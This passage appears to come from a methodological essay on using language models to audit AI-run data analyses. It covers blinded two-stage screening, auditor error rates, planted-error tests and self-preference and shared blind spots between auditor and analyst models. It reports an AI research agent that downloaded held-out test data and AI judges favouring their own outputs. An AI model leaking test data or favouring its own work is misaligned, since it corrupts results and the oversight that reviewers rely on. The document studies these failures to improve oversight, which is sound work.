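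Fixing the method before the estimate is known therefore prevents an auditor from choosing it based on the result, but the conclusion can still depend on which model chooses the method. Agreement between models also doesn't show that a rating is correct, because they may share a mistaken convention. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that ten papers are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate and call for a benchmark that includes findings known to be robust and analyses with known weaknesses.

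### Advice after the results

Gao and Xiao designed this system after their experiment with 150 agents, in which written AI reviews changed the spread of estimates by less than 11% for every hypothesis. In response to the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure. But across all six hypotheses, only 28% of the estimates moved towards the median, while 36% moved away from it.

After the agents saw the top-rated reports, the spread of estimates within the measures they converged on shrank by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using one standard measure switched to the one in the top-rated reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents measuring it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those measuring it in shares switched to dollars. Since most of each group switched to the other's measure, they hadn't discovered which one was better, and imitation is a convincing explanation.

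The experiment doesn't show that auditors who see results miss errors. Much of the variation came from defensible choices that a good reviewer had no reason to remove, and the reviewers could only advise. No comparison group of reviewers judged the methods without seeing the results. The last stage does give a good reason to hide other runs' estimates from both analysts and auditors, since agreement looks the same whether it comes from copying or from evidence.

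### One verdict for each choice

An auditor that reads runs separately may also treat the same choice differently across runs. Suppose two soccer analysts both ignore the repeated rows for each player, and one reports p = 0.03 while the other reports p = 0.40. An auditor might examine the first run's standard errors closely and not check the second's. Rating the choice once and applying the rating to both runs would prevent this.

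Gao and Xiao can do this because their system lists the options first. Balaji and colleagues' ForkSCOPE instead recovers the choices from existing analyses. It extracts each decision from the code, groups different descriptions of the same action into one option, and then groups competing options into a "fork". A model places two options in different forks if one competent analyst could do both in the same script, since such options don't compete.

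Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the soccer data. They found 3,946 individual decisions, which they reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks were rare. When they repeated the process from scratch, the total number of forks varied, but all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached were the same each time. A reviewer could therefore start with those 40 and cover the choices that most analysts faced.

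Their viewer also hides the direction in which each option pushes the answer, so that reviewers judge options on their merits. It does show how much each fork contributes to the variation in outcomes. The blinding is only partial, because anyone who knows statistics can guess that ignoring repeated rows will make p-values smaller, and so can an AI auditor.

Working from existing runs captures choices that nobody thought to list. Omitting a choice can matter a lot, as in Gao and Xiao's Paper I. The original assessment adjusted every specification for a difference in trends between groups, and 10% of the specifications supported the published conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol never listed that adjustment, and 46% of its specifications supported the conclusion. But a list made in advance can include a good option that every analyst overlooked.

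Choice-level ratings can't replace a verdict on the whole run. Two choices that are each acceptable may be invalid together, so Gao and Xiao's rating agent also has to identify bad combinations. Rating "logistic regression" as valid does not show whether a particular analyst fitted that model. ForkSCOPE organises choices for review without settling which are valid. Balaji and colleagues tested whether it groups choices consistently, and three of the authors labelled samples for comparison, but they did not test the accuracy of any validity verdicts.

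### A two-stage screen

A team could combine these approaches by hiding the estimates at first and checking them later. Nobody has tested this exact design on AI analysis runs, but each part is straightforward to build.

| | First stage: method | Second stage: execution and report |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor sees | The question, estimand, data description and all code, including abandoned attempts, with estimates and p-values removed | The full transcript, the rerun results and the report |
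| It decides | Whether the variables, design and statistical method are valid, and which diagnostic tests the run must pass | Whether the run took place, the numbers match, the diagnostics pass and the conclusion follows |
| It can reject for | A wrong estimand, a wrong variable or an unsuitable method | Fabrication, a coding error that can't be repaired or a failed diagnostic |

The transcript used in the first stage should keep sample sizes, missing-data counts and error messages, because an auditor needs them to judge the method. It should also keep abandoned attempts, which are the best evidence of a specification search. It should leave out comments that reveal the result, such as "the effect is now significant". Code can remove most of the numbers that reveal the result, but someone should check a sample of the edited transcripts for leaks.

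The second stage should run as a separate call to the model that includes the list of required diagnostics but leaves out the first auditor's scores, such as a 9 out of 10 for the method. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how an earlier score left in a model's context affects its next one. The study tested two remedies in a numerical task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

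If a run's conclusion doesn't follow from its estimate, the second stage should correct the conclusion and keep the run. If a run's robustness checks disagree, the second stage should record the disagreement for readers rather than reject the run, since rejecting it would again penalize borderline results.

The second auditor sometimes detects a flaw in the method that the first one missed. It is better to send the flawed choice back to the first stage and apply the new rating to every run that made it, regardless of their results. Rejecting only the run where the flaw was detected would let the result influence the verdict again.

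## How often auditors are right

An auditor can err by passing an invalid run or by rejecting a valid one. Measuring how often each error occurs requires a set of runs already known to be valid or invalid, and such sets are hard to produce. Much of the evidence on auditors therefore comes from other material, such as research papers, single claims and benchmark tasks, and only part of it applies to analysis runs.

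### Two error rates and a correction for chance

Suppose an auditor and an expert who is never wrong judge the same 100 runs.

| | Auditor rejects | Auditor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Valid | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The detection rate is 24/30, or 80%, and the false rejection rate is 7/70, or 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, because an auditor can raise its detection rate just by being stricter, and one that rejected every run would detect all the invalid ones.

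The auditor and the expert agree on 87 of the 100 runs, but an auditor that passed everything unread would agree with the expert on 70. Cohen's kappa corrects for this using κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share the two would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rejection rate. Here *p*ₑ is 0.30 × 0.31 + 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.576, so κ is (0.87 − 0.576)/(1 − 0.576), or 0.69. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the auditor that passes everything gets 0.

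Kappa and precision also depend on how many of the runs are invalid. If the same auditor screens 1,000 runs of which only 50 are invalid, it rejects 40 invalid runs and 95 valid ones. Its error rates on valid and invalid runs are unchanged, but 70% of its rejections are now wrong and kappa drops to 0.39. Test designers often make half of their items faulty, as Luo and colleagues did. Precision and F1 from such a test will be higher than the same auditor would achieve on a batch of mostly valid runs.

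### Three sources of right answers

The simplest way to know that an analysis is faulty is to plant the fault, because the experimenter then knows what changed and where. But planted faults may differ from the ones AI analysts make by themselves, and may be easier to find. The original analysis may also have faults that nobody noticed, in which case a correct objection counts as a false alarm.

Expert labels cover faults that arose naturally, but they are slow to produce, and experts miss faults too, as the orthopaedic reviewers in Emerson's experiment did. To save time, researchers often ask experts to check only the items the auditor flagged. This measures the auditor's precision but not how many faults it missed.

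The easiest way to check an auditor is to compare its verdicts with those of another auditor. When two auditors give opposite verdicts on a run, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of runs, their error rates must average at least 5%. The average could be much higher, because both auditors may make the same mistake, so high agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

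### The check on Bertran and colleagues' auditor

Two authors manually checked Bertran and colleagues' auditor on a stratified subset of the runs, a sample drawn separately from several groups. They found no major disagreements that would change substantive conclusions. The February version of the paper gives no sample size or error rates.

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the sample size. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 30 runs is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and finding none in 300 runs with a rate of up to about 1%. The standard was also loose. "No major disagreements" allows minor ones, and if "substantive conclusions" means those of the whole study, a wrong verdict on a single run would be unlikely to change them.

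A team could measure both error rates without reading all 4,946 transcripts. Suppose experts read 100 of the 3,303 runs that passed and 100 of the 1,643 that didn't, without knowing which were which. They judge 5 of the passed runs invalid and 20 of the excluded runs valid. Scaled up to the full pool, the numbers look like this:

| | Excluded | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 1,314 | 165 |
| Valid | 329 | 3,138 |

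For the whole screen, including the check for missing outputs, the detection rate would be 89% (1,314/1,479) and the false rejection rate 9% (329/3,467). But the estimate that 5% of passed runs are invalid comes from only 100 runs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. That uncertainty alone puts the detection rate between 78% and 95%. The number of invalid runs that pass is the hardest quantity to measure, because experts have to read many sound runs to find a few bad ones. A team that can read only a fixed number of runs should choose more of them from those that passed.

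Luo and colleagues and Salunkhe and colleagues did compare auditors with human labels on complete runs, though the runs were machine-learning projects.

### Claims that contradict the record

*DiscoveryAgent* describes a system in which AI agents test hypotheses in rounds and save every query, result and version of the code, so that an audit agent can search the record afterwards. To test the audit agent, the team took 50 claims from the final report of a project on variable stars (stars whose brightness changes) and had Claude models falsify 25 of them. The models used eight types of falsification, such as changing a number, inflating an effect, deleting a caveat or claiming a validation that never took place. The team made five versions of the test, each with a different set of 25 claims falsified.

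The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. The auditor's F1 score averaged 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone.

The paper's main text gives only F1, but the design limits what the two error rates could be. If the auditor flags *T* of the 25 false claims and *F* of the 25 true ones, F1 is 2*T*/(*T* + *F* + 25). An F1 of 0.965 requires *T* to be at least 23.3 and *F* to be at most 1.8. With the record, the auditor therefore caught at least about 93% of the false claims and wrongly flagged at most about 7% of the true ones. With the report alone, the same formula gives a detection rate between 15% and 31%.

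These results are excellent, but the task was narrow. After the research was finished, the team altered claims to make them false, so each false claim contradicted something in the record and the auditor only had to find the contradiction. A soccer run that analyses yellow cards and accurately says so contains no such contradiction. The team notes that the test measures how well auditors find errors in research records, not scientific correctness. All 50 claims also come from a single project, so the five versions of the test are less independent than they seem.

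The same auditor did worse on the records of Kosmos, a commercial AI scientist, and of a general coding agent working in a loop. In one Kosmos report, a falsified claim gave the share of stars with data in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary referred to another file for the true value. For the coding agent, the team had deleted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was still in the record, but it was spread over several experiments.

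Of the falsifications described, the deleted warning most resembles a methodological fault, since reusing data in this way makes a model look better than it is. An auditor of analysis runs will meet many similar faults, where no single line of the transcript is wrong and the auditor can see the problem only by considering several steps together.

Audit agents found some real faults of this sort in the team's own projects. In one, the research agent had downloaded held-out test data for its protein task. In another, it had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their symbols, so all genes starting with CD became one family. Either fault would be grounds for rejecting an analysis. But the team doesn't know how many similar faults its auditors missed, so it can't calculate a detection rate from these finds.

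### Reviewers with an auditor's help

*DiscoveryAgent* also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. Language models proposed 75 errors to insert into a paper based on an early stage of the protein project. The researchers discarded duplicates, easy errors and those nobody could be expected to find in an hour, then inserted the remaining 36. Eight people each had an hour to review the paper. Four had its code and were not allowed to use AI. The other four also had the project's full record and an audit agent they could question about it.

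| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

People with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors, as the paper's abstract states, but they found only 3.5 errors out of 36, or about 10%. A similar auditor caught over 90% of the false claims when it had a numbered list of 50 claims to check. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the errors in this paper were designed to be harder and the reviewers had little time. Some of the gap probably still comes from the task, since an auditor of analysis runs has to read a long document and decide which claims to check, which is harder than checking whether a given claim is true.

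With four people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. One group also had both an AI assistant and more evidence, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The 19 findings that matched nothing on the list may be real errors, since an AI-written paper can easily have errors that nobody planted. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error and withdrew it after the participant pointed to a figure that explained the discrepancy, an objection that nobody would be there to raise in a fully automatic screen.

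### Errors planted in clinical trial papers

The highest detection rates come from medicine. *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, an October 2026 preprint from Ruslan Rust's group at the University of Southern California, extends a 2008 experiment on peer review. According to GeekWeek, a Polish technology site that covered the preprint, 607 reviewers in that experiment assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained deliberate methodological errors, such as flawed randomisation of patients. They found 27% of the errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with nine major errors per paper. Reviewers found about three on average, and nearly a quarter of them found one or none.

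Rust's group gave the same kind of test to 15 language models, none specially trained for medical papers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and even the weakest model found more than half. Because the 2008 papers could have been in the models' training data, the group also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the originals. The best model found 99% of these errors, so memorization is unlikely to explain the high scores.

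The comparison with human reviewers favours the models in two ways. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, so a reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection, stop there and score one out of nine. Nihar Shah, a co-author of Luo's study, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models also had modern guidance on how to run trials, some of which was not yet common in 2008. The gap between 27% and 96% therefore reflects thoroughness and newer standards as well as skill. For screening, however, thoroughness is an advantage, and a model's thoroughness doesn't decline over repeated runs.

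The false alarms are harder to interpret. On papers without planted errors, the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of "cases". If a case is a whole paper, these figures are close to false rejection rates, and are fairly tolerable for the better models. But a case could also be one of the places in a paper where an error might have been. With nine such places per paper and independent mistakes, a rate of 14% per place would produce at least one false alarm in 74% of papers, and a rate of 29% would do so in 95% of papers. Such an auditor could still be useful for listing points to check, but it couldn't decide by itself which papers to reject.

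Some of these alarms may also have been correct, because an unaltered paper can still have faults, which is the weakness of planted-fault tests described above. The models' most common objection to unaltered papers in leading journals, including *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, was that the conclusions went further than the results.

Trial papers are also easier to audit than analysis runs. Trials follow strict designs that medical journals have standardised over decades, so a model can detect what is missing from a randomisation section. But AI analysts can structure an observational analysis in many ways. An error written into a paper is also visible in the text, whereas the faults in Luo's test often showed only in the logs and code.

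### Errors nobody planted

Tests on real errors have given much lower detection rates, though with older models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The papers' authors and human annotators confirmed the errors. No model tested detected more than about 21% of them.

Part of the difference between 21% and 96% must come from better models, because SPOT predates the ones Rust's group used. Part probably comes from the kind of error, because those in SPOT had survived peer review and so were ones that careful readers overlook, while an experimenter who plants an error usually makes it a recognisable textbook mistake. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on SPOT would show how much of the gap remains.

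*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models against CONSORT, a checklist of what a report on a randomised trial should contain. The models recognised items that a paper had reported well, but they did not reliably detect omissions or flaws in the method. If most items in most papers are fine, a model like this can agree with experts on nearly all of them, so a single agreement score can hide the errors that matter for screening. In the example with 50 invalid runs out of 1,000, an auditor that passed every run would agree with the experts 95% of the time.

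### Defects in benchmark tasks

Auditors can be tested on benchmark tasks, which contain naturally occurring faults and come with code to inspect. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In a typical defect, the instructions don't specify the order in which to sort records, but the test accepts only one. The auditor reported major defects in 25.7% of the tasks.

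People then checked samples of the auditor's findings. They confirmed 73% of 56 major issues (54 according to an appendix) under a strict standard and 91% when they included partial matches. For 30 minor issues, the figures were 63% and 83%. These figures measure precision but not how many defects the auditor missed, because nobody in this check read the tasks it had called clean.

Wang and colleagues compared an auditor's findings with fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line, had proposed to their own tasks without seeing the audit. The fixes addressed 21 separate issues. The auditor, which was based on Claude Opus 4.6 and could also read records of agents attempting the tasks, found 14 of the issues (67%), or 17 counting partial matches. I know of few better sources of ground truth than these fixes, since the faults were real and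 people had found them worth fixing. But with only 21 issues, the 95% confidence interval for the 67% runs from about 45% to 83%.

The maintainers' list was also incomplete. The auditor reported defects in 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched. The team reviewed the auditor's 11 findings on the seven most serious of these tasks and judged eight correct. Scoring against the maintainers' list alone would have counted those eight as false alarms. The same can happen whenever a team scores an auditor against expert labels, because some of the auditor's apparent mistakes may be faults that the experts missed.

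Wang and colleagues' prompt also defines the levels of severity, which Bertran and colleagues' doesn't. An issue is minor if a competent developer could work out the expected solution with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would make up for what the task leaves out. The prompt suggests imagining five competent developers who haven't seen the tests, and judging whether most would write solutions that the tests reject. In a version for data analysis, the auditor might imagine five statisticians who know the question and the data, and judge whether most would refuse to count the estimate. Auditors would still have to use judgement, but they would all be using the same standard.

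Benchmark tasks are closer to analysis runs than trial papers are, because the auditor has to compare instructions, code and files. They are easier to audit in one respect, because a task always comes with some way to check an answer and often with a reference solution, which an open research question doesn't have. The auditor can look for conflicts between these materials and the instructions.

### Agreement when most answers are no

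Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) compared one AI system with another in *AutoAnalysis*. They built a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of human-AI collaboration that updates itself as new papers appear. AI agents do nearly all the work. One agent screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers and kept 2,403. Another read those papers, included 420 and extracted their results.

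The audited agents ran on OpenAI models. An audit agent based on Claude Fable 5.1 then repeated a random sample of 30 decisions at each step. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions. In the results extracted from 30 papers, it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

The agreement figures are less impressive given that most papers were excluded. Only 16% of the papers passed the screening step, and 17% of those passed the next one. An auditor that always answered "exclude" would have agreed with about 84% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report kappa, but we can estimate it if we assume that the audit agent included papers at the same rates as the agents it checked. Chance agreement is then 74% at the first step and 71% at the second, which gives kappas of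 roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

Those estimates are rough because they come from samples of only 30. The confidence interval is 74% to 97% for the 90% figure and 66% to 93% for the 83% figure. The disagreements at the screening step concerned borderline papers. At the next step, the audit agent disagreed on papers whose full text it had been unable to get. The 83% therefore partly reflects access to papers, and the auditor's judgement may have been better than the kappa of 0.4 suggests. An auditor that can't open a file should have a third answer, such as "unable to judge", so that nobody mistakes a missing file for a bad analysis.

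The hand check of extraction found no errors, which is encouraging, but it covered only 30 papers, so by the 3/*n* rule the result is still compatible with errors in up to 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues, who checked 30 papers for each step, call this a sanity check rather than a reliability study. In their limitations, they write that agreement with an audit agent doesn't establish accuracy, and that models from different families may make similar errors.

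Choosing papers for a meta-analysis is like screening data analyses in that both end in a decision to include or exclude. But the criteria for choosing papers are mostly factual, such as whether an experiment had human participants and whether it reported a standard deviation. Whether a regression suits a dataset is more debatable, and two auditors would probably agree on it less often.

### Asking the same auditor twice

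An auditor may also give different verdicts on the same transcript, because a model's word choices are partly random. Anyone who repeated the screening would then keep a somewhat different set of runs.

How consistent a model's answers are seems to depend on the question. *DiscoveryAgent* used GPT-5.6 Sol to decide which of its reviewers' findings matched a planted error, and repeated this five times. This was a factual question, and the answers were identical all five times for 53 of 54 findings. The paper's audits were less consistent on difficult claims. Three of six caught an inflated coverage figure, and five of nine caught a falsified error rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol did all these audits, as the paper's wording suggests, then the same model gave different verdicts on the same false claim, although the other claims it was checking may have differed between audits.

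Wang and colleagues audited the tasks in eight benchmarks with and without records of agents attempting them. On average, only 53% of the major issues found with the records were also major issues in the audit without them. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the extra evidence, which is plausible, since some defects become apparent only when an agent attempts the task. But two audits with identical evidence would also differ somewhat. Repeating one of the audits unchanged would show how much of the remaining 47% is due to chance.

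A team can measure an auditor's repeatability without experts or labels by running it several times on the same few hundred transcripts. Disagreement between runs gives a minimum error rate, just as disagreement between two auditors does. If two runs give opposite verdicts on 12% of transcripts, at least 6% of the verdicts are wrong.

Repeated readings also show whether an auditor misses the same invalid runs every time, which can't be determined from its detection rate. For example, two auditors might both detect 80% of invalid runs. Auditor A has an 80% chance of rejecting any invalid run on each reading, while auditor B always rejects the same 80% and never rejects the other 20%. Taking the majority verdict from three readings of each run raises A's detection rate to about 90% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³) but leaves B's at 80%. Real auditors are presumably somewhere in between, catching some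 faults every time, some occasionally and some never.

A stricter rule is to reject a run if the auditor rejects it on any of the three readings. Auditor A would then detect 99% of invalid runs, but if it also had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a valid run at each reading, its false rejection rate would rise from 10% to 27%. The majority rule would instead lower that rate from 10% to 3%.

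It makes sense to have a person review the runs with split verdicts. These should be a small share of all runs, and another opinion is most likely to change the outcome there. The same person should also review a few unanimous verdicts, because an auditor that misses a fault every time is as consistent as one that is right every time.

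## When the auditor and the analyst are the same or similar models

Running the same auditor again doesn't help with a fault that it misses every time. A different auditor may catch the fault, unless both models have the same weakness. A model may also judge its own analyses more leniently than other models' work.

### Three problems behind one complaint

Critics usually object that an auditor sharing a model with the analyst isn't independent. They may mean self-preference, shared blind spots or the influence of the analyst's wording, and each affects the verdicts differently.

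Self-preference means that an auditor passes its own model's runs more readily than equally good runs by other models. Too many of that model's invalid runs then enter the pool of accepted runs, which makes it unfair to compare analyst models by exclusion rate. A familiar style or method may be enough to cause this, even if the auditor doesn't recognise the work as its own.

A shared blind spot is an error that the analyst makes and the auditor doesn't treat as one. If neither model treats the repeated rows in the soccer data as a problem, runs that ignore the repetition will pass. The auditor would pass the same error in a competitor's run, so this isn't favouritism. Both models can also wrongly classify a sound method as invalid. The analyst then avoids that method, and the auditor rejects other models' runs for using it.

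An auditor may also adopt the analyst's stated conclusion, as Arslan's auditor did in the supply-chain simulation. This can happen with any pair of models, so switching to another developer's auditor wouldn't prevent it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 as analyst and auditor

Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the auditor and one of the four analysts. The table shows the share of each analyst's runs that the screen excluded.

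| Analyst model | Standard persona | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking | All five personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% | 48% |

Each model and persona averaged about 250 runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 19%. Sonnet 4.5 may have been the better analyst, or the auditor may have been lenient with it.

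Exclusion rates can't distinguish between these explanations. If a share *q* of a model's runs is invalid, an auditor with detection rate *D* and false rejection rate *F* rejects a share *qD* + (1 − *q*)*F* of the model's runs. If *F* is zero, Sonnet's 5% exclusion rate could mean that about 6% of its runs were invalid and the auditor caught 80% of those, or equally that 20% were invalid, much like Qwen3 235B's, and the auditor caught 25%.

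Some of the difference is probably real. Truncated reports made up 38% of the Qwen models' exclusions, and truncation is an objective fault. If that share was the same for both Qwen models, the auditor excluded about 16% of Qwen3 235B's runs for other faults, slightly less than Sonnet's total of 18%. The auditor also did not obviously favour Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model. Under the standard persona, it excluded Haiku's runs as often as Qwen3 Coder's and more often than Qwen3 235B's. But Haiku is a small model, and its runs may have warranted an even higher exclusion rate.

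The confirmation-seeking personas provide the best evidence against strong favouritism. Under these prompts, the screen excluded 41% and 48% of Sonnet's runs, a higher share than of Haiku's, so the auditor wasn't passing almost everything from its own model. Sonnet's exclusion rate rose by 36 points from the standard prompt to the milder confirmation-seeking one, so the auditor responded to bad practice in Sonnet's runs too. The rise was 10 points for Haiku, 14 for Qwen3 235B and 53 for Qwen3 Coder.

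The auditor could still have been moderately lenient. The prompts called for an uncorrected specification search, so perhaps 90% of the resulting runs were invalid. If so, an auditor that excluded only 41% of the runs passed more than half of the invalid ones. The full transcript may also have included the analyst's prompt, which would have given the auditor written evidence of the search and an easy reason to reject the run. Self-preference would matter more in close cases, where the transcript doesn't settle whether the analysis is valid.

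Sonnet 4.5 was probably a better analyst under neutral prompts, but these figures don't rule out a modest advantage from having its own model as auditor.

### Crossing auditors with analysts

To separate the two explanations, several auditors have to judge the same runs from several analysts. Let *P*(*a*, *m*) be the share of model *m*'s runs that auditor *a* passes. For model A, another analyst B and an outside auditor C, the self-preference of A is

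[*P*(A, A) − *P*(A, B)] − [*P*(C, A) − *P*(C, B)].

The first bracket is the gap that auditor A finds between its own runs and B's. The second is the gap that C finds between the same two sets of runs. The subtractions remove any real difference in quality that both auditors detect, along with each auditor's general strictness. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. C should come from a third developer. If B were the comparison auditor, the formula would give the sum of A's and B's self-preferences.

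Bertran and colleagues have only the first row of the table below, which uses the standard persona. The other two rows are invented.

| Auditor | Passes Sonnet 4.5's runs | Passes Qwen3 235B's runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (actual) | 95% | 81% | 14 points |
| Outside auditor, if Sonnet is just better | 91% | 77% | 14 points |
| Outside auditor, if Sonnet favours itself | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

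With the second row, self-preference is 14 − 14 = 0, although the outside auditor is stricter. With the third, it is 14 − 4 = 10 points. The transcripts already exist, so the team would only need more readings. With 250 runs from each analyst, the 10-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 points if the four pass rates were independent. The real margin is probably smaller because both auditors read the same runs.

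A positive result doesn't prove bias, however. Sonnet 4.5 might understand survey weights better than the outside auditor, both as analyst and as auditor. It would then use the weights correctly and rightly pass its own runs, while the outside auditor wrongly rejected some of them. Only expert labels can show which auditor was right.

Labels are also the only way to find a blind spot that every model shares. Suppose 20 of 100 soccer runs ignore the repeated rows and every auditor passes all 100. The auditors agree perfectly and the formula gives zero, but the detection rate is also zero. Adding more auditors with the same blind spot would not raise it. The experts should label some runs that every auditor passed, not only those on which the auditors disagreed.

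If experts have labelled the runs as valid or invalid, the same design can distinguish favouritism from a blind spot. Suppose the experts find 50 invalid runs by A and 50 by B, with the same mix of faults, and outside auditor C wrongly passes 8 from each set. If auditor A passes 20 of its own and 8 of B's, it favours its own runs. If it passes 20 from each set, it has a blind spot that C doesn't share.

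### Evidence of self-preference

No published study seems to have run this crossed test on data analyses, but several have done something similar with models that judge written answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The bias for each answer is the average rank given by the other seven models minus the rank given by its own model. For example, an answer that the other models rank fourth on average and its own model ranks second has a bias of +2.

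Every model favoured its own answers when ranking, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5, 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although that average includes each judge's own answers. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so deleting the model's name from a transcript would be a weak safeguard.

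An auditor judges one run at a time, which is closer to scoring than to ranking, and the scores showed a different pattern from the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It may give low scores to every model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own answers 0.09 points lower than the other judges did, but this doesn't show that it is impartial, because it may also be a strict scorer. A difference-in-differences comparison would correct for a judge's overall strictness. Ansari and colleagues also don't yet have complete ratings from doctors, so some of the judges' high opinions of their own answers may be correct.

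Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did have human ratings. Nine older models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three trained people rated each answer. In simplified form, their regression is

judge's score = *δ* + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the answer is the judge's own) + *λ* (if it comes from a relative).

Here *δ* measures how lenient the judge is overall, and *β* measures how closely it follows the human ratings. Self-preference is *γ*, the extra credit the judge gives its own answers after accounting for the human score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the judge's score for its own answer minus a reference score, so the result also includes the judge's general leniency.

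GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families. Earlier Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, but enough to reorder closely matched models. Fogliato also co-wrote the 4,946-run study, which reports no estimate of self-preference for its auditor. The same regression would work well there, with expert verdicts in place of the human scores.

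Much of the apparent self-preference in model judges may come from their difficulty with the question. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it over a better one. They then repeated the measurement with another model's equally poor answer in its place. Across 37,448 comparisons, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, even though the judge's own answer was no longer an option.

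The remaining self-preference varied by model and task. On a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, which was 19 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for another model's. Most of the models tested are now old, and larger models tended to show more self-preference, so the remaining self-preference could be greater in today's models.

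This suggests that an auditor may pass bad runs from its own model mainly because it can't recognize them as bad. If so, replacing it with another company's model that is equally poor at recognizing them would help little.

### Mistakes shared across developers

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

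When two models came from the same developer, this agreement was only 2 points higher in the first set and 7 points higher in the second. In the first set, agreement was also 5 to 6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Two strong models from competing companies may therefore have more mistakes in common than two weak ones from the same company.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using other models' answers as the answer key. The judge models overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers they shared, and underrated stronger ones by marking correct answers wrong. An auditor can use the analyst's transcript as well as its own answer, but a team that audits a new analyst with an old model still risks rejecting methods that the old model can't evaluate.

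How often two models make the same errors depends heavily on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined hard science questions that at least one of two models answered wrongly. Both models gave the same wrong answer on 2% to 47% of these questions, depending on which of four example pairs was tested. Confidence is little help in spotting shared errors. In a small exploratory sample of 46 such questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers when asked repeatedly.

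These figures come from exam questions, and a model that makes a mistake as an analyst may still catch it as an auditor. An analyst can forget to cluster standard errors, but the auditor is prompted to check whether the analysis accounts for clustering. A written checklist can therefore help catch errors the model tends to make, if the person who wrote it thought to include them.

### Choosing a different auditor, or several

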